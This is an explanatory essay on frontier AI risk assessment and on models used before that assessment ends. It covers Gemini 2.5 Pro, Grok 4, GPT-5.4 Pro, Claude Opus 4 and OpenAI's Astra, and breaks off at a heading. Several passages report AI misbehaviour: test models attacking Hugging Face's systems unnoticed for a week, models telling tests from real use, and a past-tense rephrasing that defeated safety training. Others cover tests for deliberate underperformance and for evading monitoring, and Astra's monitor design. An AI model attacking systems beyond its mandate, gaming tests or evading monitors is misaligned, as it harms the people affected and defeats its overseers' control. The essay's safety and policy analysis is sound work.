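# Operating a Frontier AI Model Before Its Risk Assessment Is Finished

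## What an unfinished risk assessment is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Before selling such a model, its developer normally carries out a risk assessment, which consists of tests, a judgement drawn from them, and a written case that the model's risk of severe harm is acceptable. Severe harm means something like help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, not an ordinary fault such as a wrong answer to a tax question. Sometimes a developer releases a model, or has its own staff use it, before finishing parts of the assessment. This raises the question of what the developer owes the public until the assessment is finished.

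Much of what developers do here is voluntary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies on severe risks that twelve developers had published by December 2025. All twelve policies include safeguards for released models. Nine set conditions for holding back a release, nine specify when testing takes place, and only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities.

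The European Union has gone further towards a common procedure with its Code of Practice, which developers may sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out a full assessment in which the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. A signatory must complete this process before putting a model on the market.

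### The steps of an assessment

A risk assessment begins by identifying the ways a model could do severe harm. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template built mainly on the EU Code, always includes four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios and sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. Some thresholds are numerical. In METR's template, a model crosses the cyberattack threshold when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Other thresholds use words that people can interpret differently, such as OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which applies when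 a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice trying to make a known biological threat.

Testers then try to find out how close the model comes. They give it question sets and practical tasks, run trials that measure how much it improves people's performance, and hire experts to act as attackers (red-teaming). The main danger is underestimating the model's abilities. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still be able to carry them out, and somebody may later find a way around the refusals. Careful testers therefore use a version that hardly ever refuses and give it good tools. Even so, according to METR, OpenAI regards any single round of such testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, adds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers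 could miss a dangerous ability.

The safeguards also need testing. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who has access. Testers attack these safeguards and count the failures. The developer xAI, for instance, accepts a model for release only if it answers fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. A good score gives only limited assurance that the safeguards will hold. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which simply rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense defeated a model's safety training, and they warn that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have little access or few resources.

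Someone must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, advised by an internal safety group. Under the Code, developers choose their own criteria but must define and justify them in their safety framework. They must also leave a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something, the model may improve after the assessment, and users may break the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking such decisions before release.

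The developer then writes up its case. The public version is usually a system card, which some developers call a model card, and it describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Signatories of the Code must also send the EU's AI Office a fuller, confidential report before the model goes on the market. The report must give the reasons for accepting the risk and the foreseeable conditions in which they would no longer hold. The public gets a summary only "as necessary", in the wording of the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, so a regulator may hold a finished report that the public has not seen.

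Outside review, if it happens, comes last. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates publication from external review, which has its own rules on timing and access. Reviewers can find problems the developer missed. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

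It is useful to call a risk assessment finished once the developer has run the tests its policy calls for, reached its judgement on the risk and published the written case. If "finished" meant that nothing remained to learn, every model's assessment would be unfinished. Later monitoring or outside review may reopen a finished assessment. Signatories of the Code keep monitoring a model after release, and they generally have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months.

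### Three kinds of unfinished assessment

People use the same phrase, "released before the safety work was done", for situations that have little in common.

In the mildest case, the assessment is finished but the report is unpublished. For example, a developer might finish every test in March, approve the model in April, put it on sale the next day and publish the system card in June. The delay does not make the model more dangerous, because the safeguards that the assessment called for are already running. Until June, outsiders see a product on sale with no system card, as they did with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The company may say that the tests are complete, but only a regulator with the full report could confirm it.

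Missing tests are more serious than a late report. If a developer starts selling a model with its cyberattack tests complete but its biology tests booked for the following month, the developer itself does not know the model's biological risks. Until a system card appears, outsiders cannot distinguish this from a late report, and the developer has an obvious reason to describe missing tests as late paperwork. Once the card is out, readers can check it against the company's policy for gaps. That works only if the policy names its tests precisely, and a gap may also mean that the developer ran the test and withheld the result as too dangerous to publish. Independent researchers can test the product themselves, but they usually get the version with its safeguards on, which may hide what the underlying model can do.

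In the last case, the developer has not decided whether the model crosses a risk threshold. For example, a model might guide untrained volunteers through seven of ten laboratory steps, and the developer's experts might be unable to agree whether this counts as meaningful help. The developer has run all its tests, and publishing faster would not settle the question. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In effect, the companies treated the models as if they had crossed the threshold. Outsiders typically see a sentence in the system card saying that the developer cannot rule out the capability, and perhaps some tighter restrictions. They cannot see how close the call was. If the developer does not disclose its doubt, the assessment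 looks finished. OpenAI faced the same problem in its own work on Astra.

A deadline is a sensible remedy for a late report, and for missing tests if the model is also restricted until the results arrive. But a deadline may pass without settling an undecided threshold, so a rule about which safeguards apply until it is settled matters more in that case.

### When exposure begins

A model can expose people to risk well before any customer hears of it. Internal deployment means the developer's own staff and systems use a model, whether or not the company ever releases it, and leading developers have internal systems more capable than those they sell. Few people are exposed at this stage, but a model that can act on the company's computers may do damage there, and a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and runs on, takes it out of the developer's control.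 Under METR's template, the developer runs lighter, often automated tests before new teams get the model, before it gains new tools, and before it runs significant internal operations, but needs to complete the full assessment only before market release. Internal use before the full assessment is therefore ordinary practice, even under a fairly strict scheme.

A limited preview opens the model to selected customers, often vetted by the developer. The Code treats this as a safety measure, in which access widens as monitoring produces evidence. If something goes wrong, the developer has only a modest number of accounts to close.

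General release means anybody can sign up or pay for access. The developer still runs the model on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, tighten the filters or withdraw the product. A sudden withdrawal becomes more disruptive over time, as other companies build the model into their own services.

Releasing the weights is different in kind because anyone can then download the file, run it privately and pass it on. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which stops casual users, but a determined person will find another. The developer can't repair the copies people have downloaded, see what they are doing with them, or prevent them from retraining the model to remove its refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an essay on open-weight models, says there is "no undo button". There are still good reasons to release weights. Researchers can study the model closely, and people who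 could never afford to train one can adapt it, for example to a neglected language. But a developer that releases the weights before finishing its assessment can no longer act on most of what it learns from the rest of the assessment.

Released weights leave almost no room for interim safeguards, which are restrictions or controls that apply only until the assessment is complete. A developer that hosts its own model might block answers on one subject for a few weeks, or send those questions to a weaker model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, offered both as stopgaps for a model whose required safeguards were not yet ready. Neither measure would restrict someone who already has the weights.

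Assessment latency is the time from a model's first use or release to the completion of its risk assessment. Because exposure comes in stages, the latency depends on which stage one counts from. Suppose staff start using a model on 1 March, customers get it on 1 May, and the developer completes the assessment on 15 May. The latency is 75 days from internal deployment but 14 days from general release, and a company can truthfully quote the shorter figure.

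### Whether to operate early

People who would allow a model to operate before its risk assessment is finished start from the limits of testing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. In a medical setting, models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. In another study, models that researchers had adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests barely changed. The second example is weaker support than it seems, because researchers found the fault by experiment rather than through public use, so better tests might have caught it too.

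Delay also has drawbacks. Patients, scientists and businesses go without a useful tool, and a developer's customers may switch to a less careful company's model. Some developers add that the relevant risk is only what their model contributes beyond the models already available. If a rival sells something equally capable, they argue, releasing theirs a few weeks before the assessment is finished changes little. But every developer can use this argument in turn, and small additions to risk add up.

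Part of the case against operating a model this early is that it can harm people who, unlike its customers, never chose to use an unproven model, such as patients whose hospital loses its computer systems to an AI-assisted attack, or victims of faked intimate images. The developer also collects the revenue from releasing early but bears only part of the harm if things go badly, so it is likely to favour starting too soon.

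The other part is that launching removes a reason to finish the assessment. While a release is waiting for an assessment, everyone in the company who wants the release also wants the assessment finished. Once the product is selling, they no longer have that reason, and the testers have the next model to test. A slow assessment may still be open when that model is released, especially if the developer has a short release cadence (the average number of days between its new models). This is an argument from incentives, and a company with a reputation to protect or a regulator to answer to may well finish promptly.

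In other industries, a regulator can grant provisional approval, which is conditional permission to operate or sell before the evidence is complete. The evidence still required is called confirmatory evidence. This keeps the early benefits, but it relies on someone being willing to withdraw the permission if the evidence never comes.

The case for early use depends heavily on the type of harm. Wide use quickly reveals common, minor faults, but it is a poor way to learn whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because such attempts are rare and concealed, and the first clear sign might be the attack itself. A limited preview keeps some of the benefit of early use, because experts can probe the model while the developer can still withdraw it, but the developer will learn little from vetted users about how malicious strangers behave.

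## Models released before their safety reports: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 Pro

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Google, xAI and OpenAI each released a leading model without a safety report of its own. All three had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that sixteen companies made at an AI summit in Seoul. Critics accused Google in particular of breaking them. Whether it did depends on how one interprets the commitments' loose wording.

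### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models at every stage, "including before deploying that model or system", and to consider outside test results "as appropriate". Each also promised not to deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

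The companies also promised to tell the public how they did this, except where publication would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They would share the withheld detail with their home governments and explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in their assessments.

The only deadline the companies set themselves was to publish their safety frameworks, or policies on severe risks, before a summit in France in early 2025. The commitments contain no deadline for reports on individual models and do not define deployment. A company can therefore publish a report months after release and still comply with the wording, although most people would expect the report in time to help them decide whether to use the model. The promise to assess a model before deploying it is firmer, but outsiders can hardly check it until they have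 the report.

Google had made a more specific promise at the White House in July 2023, when it agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models and to include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). xAI was not part of that agreement.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with no model card. Within about a week it had made the model available to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, a newsletter article from that spring, called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety.

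On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no model card because it was an "experimental" release. Doshi said Google had already run its safety tests and would publish them when the model went into full production.

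Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release, when Google also began offering the model as a "preview". It has eight pages including the cover, and much of it concerns performance. The safety results come from five automated tests. In one, the model broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often than an older Gemini model. Google said the main safety limitations were that the model refused too many harmless requests and sounded "preachy". It listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, among the work done before release, but it gave no results and said a separate report on dangerous capabilities would follow soon.

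Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two explanations for the thin card (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google may not have finished its safety tests before the release, and may still not have finished them when the card came out. Or it may have finished them but adopted a policy of holding back the results until all its users had the model. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

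On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that added results on severe risks. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated again on 9 May, covers the March model and its successor. Google found that the March model had reached none of the company's capability thresholds. The model gave accurate and detailed answers on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects but did not consistently enable a user to complete the hardest stages of making a weapon. On a new set of hacking challenges it solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones.

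The model's hacking results passed what Google calls an alert threshold, a warning level set well below the capability threshold. Google thought a revised model might reach the capability threshold within a few months, so it began testing more often and sped up work on safeguards. The public learned that the model had passed the alert threshold, the most important finding in the assessment, more than a month after its release.

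The revised card also suggests a third explanation, that Google did not think the release had to wait for these tests. Google wrote that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. Google sets its alert thresholds so that, if one model stays below them, it can assume that no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the capability threshold. This allows a developer to release a new model based on its predecessor's results, but it relies on abilities growing fairly smoothly between rounds. The assumption held in this case, since Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the alert threshold but did not reach the capability threshold. However, Google could only confirm this by testing Gemini 2.5 Pro.

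Neither card gives dates for the severe-risk tests. Two weak hints suggest that Google had not completed them by 25 March. Its 2 April statement mentioned tests during development and "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the model's own team carry out, but not tests for dangerous capabilities. By the May version of the card, Google had also dropped the phrase placing its tests "prior to release" and moved the severe-risk tests into their own section. However, the statement may have been incomplete, and the wording change may have been ordinary editing.

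Google appears to have finished its everyday safety assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing the model, and only published the report late. Outsiders could not tell whether it had also tested for severe risks and not yet reported the results, or had not done those tests.

Google was slower still to discuss outside testing. Its April update mentioned external testers without naming them. In August it told TIME that they included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, only after the release. The institute's findings therefore came too late to influence the decision to release. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a page the campaign group PauseAI wrote before Google gave that answer, treats the company's silence about government testing as an outright breach of the Seoul commitments. This complaint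 is better founded than the group's complaint about the late card, because reporters had asked Google directly about government testing and it had declined to answer. PauseAI itself describes the late card as a breach of the commitments' spirit.

### Whether a preview should postpone the report

Google put off disclosure by labeling Gemini 2.5 Pro first "experimental" and then "preview". It published no model card during the experimental stage and no full technical report until after the preview stage, in late June. According to PauseAI, the experimental and preview models were essentially the same.

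Doshi explained that Google releases an experimental model in a limited way, collects feedback and improves the model before the production launch. This approach has some merit. Google released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May, so a long report on the March version would have been out of date within about six weeks. A strict deadline on release day might also lead testers to rush or to drop the slower, more informative tests.

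But Google had released the model in a product with hundreds of millions of users, which has none of the safety advantages of a limited preview. On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians wrote in an open letter to Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, that calling a publicly available model experimental "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that they asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish its safety reports on a set timetable, and to disclose who its outside testers were and when they did their work. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK institute and others had tested the model.

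The parliamentarians' definition of deployment is better because anyone can check whether the public has access to a model, whereas a company chooses its own labels. For a trial version, a few pages listing the completed tests, the remaining tests and the safeguards in place would be enough, without a full technical report. The developer could revise those pages as results arrived. Google published three versions of its card in just over three weeks.

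Google did wait before releasing a stronger mode called Deep Think. In *Gemini 2.5*, an announcement about the same family of models, Google said it was taking extra time to test the mode and consult safety experts. Deep Think has a separate model card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August.

In February 2025, a few weeks before Google's release, OpenAI released a research tool called Deep Research and said it had tested the tool rigorously. It published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card.

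### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card. By 17 July, Fortune had asked whether a card existed or was on its way, and xAI had not answered, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The closest thing to a reply came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI. Hendrycks denied that xAI had done no safety testing and wrote on X that it had run "dangerous capability evals", but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, called the lack of a report "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. On 29 August, at least six weeks after the release, TIME reported that xAI had still not published a safety report for the model.

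xAI responded much faster to faults that users could see. When someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it was called "MechaHitler". When someone asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. xAI explained both faults on X, adjusted the model's instructions and posted the details on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This is a fair example of what wide use is good at finding. It told nobody whether Grok 4 could help a novice make a biological weapon.

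If Hendrycks was right, xAI had finished at least some of its tests and was either late with the report or had decided against writing one. But Hendrycks did not list the tests, so important ones may have been missing. xAI may also have had a worrying result and not yet decided how to interpret it. Outsiders could not tell which of these was true. A card published later could show the results, but not whether xAI had them before July, unless it also gave the dates of the tests.

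xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, so it had not clearly promised a report by release day. It had promised to be open about how it assesses risk, and its silence is harder to reconcile with that promise.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until June 2026, found problems at xAI that publishing on time would not have fixed. It found no data on whether xAI's models could carry out AI research, and no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. If that is right, a bad test result would not necessarily have stopped xAI from releasing a model.

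### GPT-5.4 Pro

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and far more expensive version for difficult tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* reported that Pro was available to subscribers on two OpenAI plans and to programmers as a separate model. OpenAI published a system card only for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and Wang, 2026) raised the issue on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Mahajan and Wang found it by accident while preparing a study of another model, when they spent $6,000 running a set of biology questions on GPT-5.2 Pro, the previous generation, instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Pro version did noticeably better. When they looked for OpenAI's figures to compare, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had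 no system card either. OpenAI had released it on 11 December 2025, and they judged that no rival clearly surpassed it until 5 February 2026. By their estimate, the best available model for biology work that could also help someone make a weapon had been in use for about two months without published safety tests.

Their argument about GPT-5.4 Pro began with OpenAI's published scores, which put it ahead of the leading Google and Anthropic models on several tests, including web research (89.3% against 85.9% and 84.0%) and abstract puzzles (83.3% against 77.1% and 68.8%). They expected it to lead on virology questions as well. They could find no public safety results for it, and said they would bet significant money that OpenAI had not tested it as thoroughly as GPT-5.4 Thinking. They did not think it was likely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because OpenAI's filters against weapons-related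 requests would also cover it. They worried instead about the precedent, and about researchers having a false picture of what the best models could do.

These scores do not quite support the conclusion, because they compare GPT-5.4 Pro with other companies' models. Whether Pro needed its own safety tests depends on how far it exceeds GPT-5.4 Thinking. Mahajan and Wang's evidence about that difference was their accidental result from the previous generation and OpenAI's decision to charge much more for Pro and list it separately.

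Commenters supplied context that the post had lacked, and the two added a prominent correction. Pro is probably the same underlying model as Thinking, with software around it that produces several lines of reasoning and picks the best. OpenAI had also been releasing Pro versions without their own cards since o3-pro in 2025, and other people had already complained. In the o3-pro announcement, OpenAI referred readers to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same. In the GPT-5 system card, it called the ordinary version's results "strong proxies" for the pro version and did not repeat most of the tests. It made an exception for biology, where GPT-5 was near OpenAI's "High" threshold and the extra computing might have raised its scores.

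One commenter set out the likely reasoning behind this. A proper assessment of a model should already cover what people could do by building software around it, including malicious software, so the approval still holds when OpenAI builds the software itself. This is a good argument if the original testers tried running the model many times and choosing the best answer. If they did not, the assessment of GPT-5.4 Thinking also has a gap, because customers can get fairly close to Pro's performance by doing the same thing.

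OpenAI's practice with GPT-5 seems a sensible basis for a rule that developers should test the stronger version of a model separately whenever the ordinary version is close to a threshold. The rule matters most when the ordinary version is just below the threshold. It might have changed little for GPT-5.4 in cybersecurity, because OpenAI already rated the Thinking version "High", according to the review *GPT-5.4 is a substantial upgrade*.

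OpenAI could also help by stating its decision each time. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote of o3-pro that if the company had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, it should "just say that". Mahajan and Wang found no such statement for GPT-5.4 Pro. Without knowing what OpenAI had tried, outsiders could not tell whether the assessment was finished when the Thinking card came out, as OpenAI's reasoning implies, or whether tests were missing.

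### Fast assessment by outsiders

Mahajan and Wang proposed that outsiders stop relying on developers for this information. A team of one to three people at an existing organisation would prepare a large set of tests in advance and run them as soon as a company released a major model without a substantial system card. It would then publish a report on how far the model could help with catastrophic misuse and whether it showed signs of scheming or other misbehaviour. They suggested starting with what they called the "easy button", a set of four existing tools including a virology test and Petri, a program that looks for misbehaviour.

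A larger version of the project would write new tests, look inside models for signs that they were deliberately underperforming, and present the findings to government officials. Mahajan and Wang also wanted more people outside the companies to read system cards in full within days of publication, and wanted the companies to agree on common tests so that readers could compare their models.

They expected cost to be the main obstacle, although they reported early interest from possible supporters. Their own mistake gives some idea of the amounts, since running one set of questions on one expensive model cost $6,000. A foundation or government institute could easily afford that, though it is a lot for a hobbyist.

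A more serious difficulty is that outsiders usually have to test the model with its safeguards on. Good answers to virology questions would still be useful evidence of a dangerous ability, but if the model refused, testers would learn little about what it can do. The method would work better on open-weight models, where testers can remove the refusals, and Mahajan and Wang thought it would be especially useful for Chinese ones. For hosted models, a developer could make the results far more informative by giving testers a version that rarely refuses.

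Such a team would also start work only after the public had access, so it might shorten the wait from weeks to days but could not replace testing before release. One commenter on the post thought only legislation would make companies publish their own results. California now requires large developers to publish a report by release day.

### Publication practice by late 2026

Google published a model card and safety results when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, which Zvi, a blogger who reviews most major releases, considered an improvement on Gemini 2.5. It reported its severe-risk findings separately in the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. By August 2026, Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, had entries for a range of smaller and specialised models. The list gives the date each card was last updated, so it does not show whether every card was ready on release day.

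Companies still differed in how well they shared information in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and xAI a D. DeepSeek and Mistral each got a D-, and neither had published a full safety framework. Each grade averages seven experts' judgements on a broad set of questions, including public policy and incident reporting, so it is only a rough guide to whether a company publishes on time.

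Cards also varied greatly in length. The main text of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card is at least 32 pages long, four times as long as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted eight pages on severe risks and half a page on outside testing in the 17-page version of Google's card.

A short model card can be more useful than a long one if it answers the right question. Google could have settled Bankston's doubts about Gemini 2.5 Pro with one line giving the dates of its severe-risk tests. *GPT-5.4 is a substantial upgrade* notes that the cards for small upgrades mostly repeat earlier ones. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that companies rarely explain how they interpret their results or what result would change their minds, and that nobody holds them to account for testing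 well.

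## OpenAI's Astra: working on a model whose danger rating was undecided

In August 2026, OpenAI could not tell whether Astra, a model it had not yet released, had crossed the highest threshold for cyberattacks in its safety policy. It kept working on Astra under tighter controls, announced after 25 days that the model had crossed the threshold, and released it two days later. In May 2025, Anthropic had been similarly unsure about a model it was preparing to sell.

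### The precedent of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy at the time sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. That level includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds defences against more sophisticated attackers, but not against states.

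According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the tests that mattered most for this decision. The company had not established that Opus 4 crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but it could not rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 anyway, as "a precautionary and provisional action", according to the announcement reproduced on Longterm Wiki. It had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

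Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains the rule behind this choice. The stronger safeguards apply if a model has reached the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

The default in Anthropic's rule gives a developer that believes its model is harmless a reason to finish testing, because poor testing leaves the heavier safeguards in place. If those safeguards applied only once tests had proved a danger, a developer could avoid them by testing badly.

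The rule has two weaknesses. The company decides what counts as ruling a danger out, and the rule assumes that the stronger safeguards already exist. Anthropic had them ready because, when it launched Sonnet 3.7, it expected that a model might soon need them. A developer without them has to hold the model back or stop working on it.

### What unnecessary caution costs

If Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic and its customers put up with safeguards they did not need. Programs called classifiers checked the model's inputs and outputs, which took a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked harmless questions. Anthropic aimed them at a narrow class of weapons-related material, so the people most likely to notice were those doing legitimate work on similar material, such as scientists studying dangerous viruses. Anthropic also applied more than 100 security controls, including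 one that required two people to authorise access to the model's weights and another that limited how fast data could leave the company's systems.

Most of this burden can be reversed, unlike the theft of a model's weights or an attack with a biological weapon. Anthropic said it would keep studying Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

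Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, L the harm the extra safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the burden they impose while the question is open. The safeguards are worth keeping when p × L is greater than C. If L is very large, even a small p is enough. But C grows with every month the question stays open, and if the company never returns to it, the provisional safeguards become permanent without anyone having decided that they should.

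Caution hinders more legitimate work in cybersecurity than in biology, because defenders do much of what attackers do. Both look for flaws in software and write programs to show that a flaw is real.

### From 7 August to 3 September

OpenAI was already dealing with an accident when the question about Astra came up. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that in July, models OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and that OpenAI did not find out until a week later. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best released model, and an unreleased one that the company has since deactivated. Astra was not involved.

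On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert judgement. A model is Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important real-world systems and write working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

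OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet a new set of security controls and continued the work that did. The company voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought OpenAI might be the first leading lab to slow one of its own models over cyber risk. That February, Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to pause training in some circumstances.

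The pause was only partly voluntary, because OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold until it had worked out further protections, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI acted before it had confirmed the rating, applying the same rule as Anthropic had with Opus 4. Unlike Anthropic, it still had to build some of the safeguards.

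OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an update published on 18 August, disclosed that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to secure systems. Safety research was due to move first. The update also described a two-week pause, after the Hugging Face attack, in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. This pause would probably have happened whatever Astra's rating. OpenAI was also delaying its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

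The same day, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It was therefore revising its rules while applying them to the first model to reach their top level.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the current version was Critical and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. Some small experimental runs were still on hold.

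OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and programmers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared the same day, so the assessment latency was zero counted from release but at least 27 days counted from internal use, and longer if staff had been using Astra before 7 August.

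### The interim safeguards

OpenAI's measures fall into four types, and most of them outlasted the doubt that had prompted them.

| Type | While the rating was undecided | After OpenAI settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Separate test environments, restricted network and tool access, sealed-off "sandboxes" for running code | Continued for internal work |
| Access limits | Encryption and tighter control of the weights; a pause on work that did not meet the new controls | Protection of the weights continued; the largest training run resumed; only vetted users got the strongest cyber abilities |
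| Monitoring | Automatic checks on all of Astra's work with tools, including training and tests | Continued inside OpenAI and extended to most customer use with tools |
| Outside testing | Planned tests by government agencies and safety organisations | Results in the system card; some testing continued |

Strictly speaking, only the pauses were interim safeguards. The other measures were early versions of what a Critical model would need anyway, so little of the effort was wasted once OpenAI had confirmed the rating. If Astra had been rated High instead, OpenAI could have relaxed some of those measures.

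Monitoring was the most elaborate safeguard. Detectors inside the model check every piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. In the most serious cases, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

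The customer version of the monitor runs alongside Astra, so the model may do something harmful before the monitor intervenes. For some requests from programmers, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot stop the work.

The limits on access greatly reduced what ordinary customers could do. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra with its standard safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to write a program showing that a software flaw could be attacked. With Daybreak Blue, a scheme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. A small group of "alpha testers" responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government, got the advanced abilities first.

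The burden fell on everyone else who defends computer systems. OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would block some legitimate security work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported, and that its monitors might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. Hugging Face had just faced a similar problem. While defending itself against OpenAI's models in July, it tried to use Anthropic's, which refused to help, so it turned to an open Chinese model, according to Forlini.

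OpenAI delayed Astra by four weeks, but outside testers had much less time than that. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete some of its planned tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring. OpenAI used the delay mainly to improve its own systems, and giving outside testers a few more days would have been a small addition.

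### The evidence for the Critical rating

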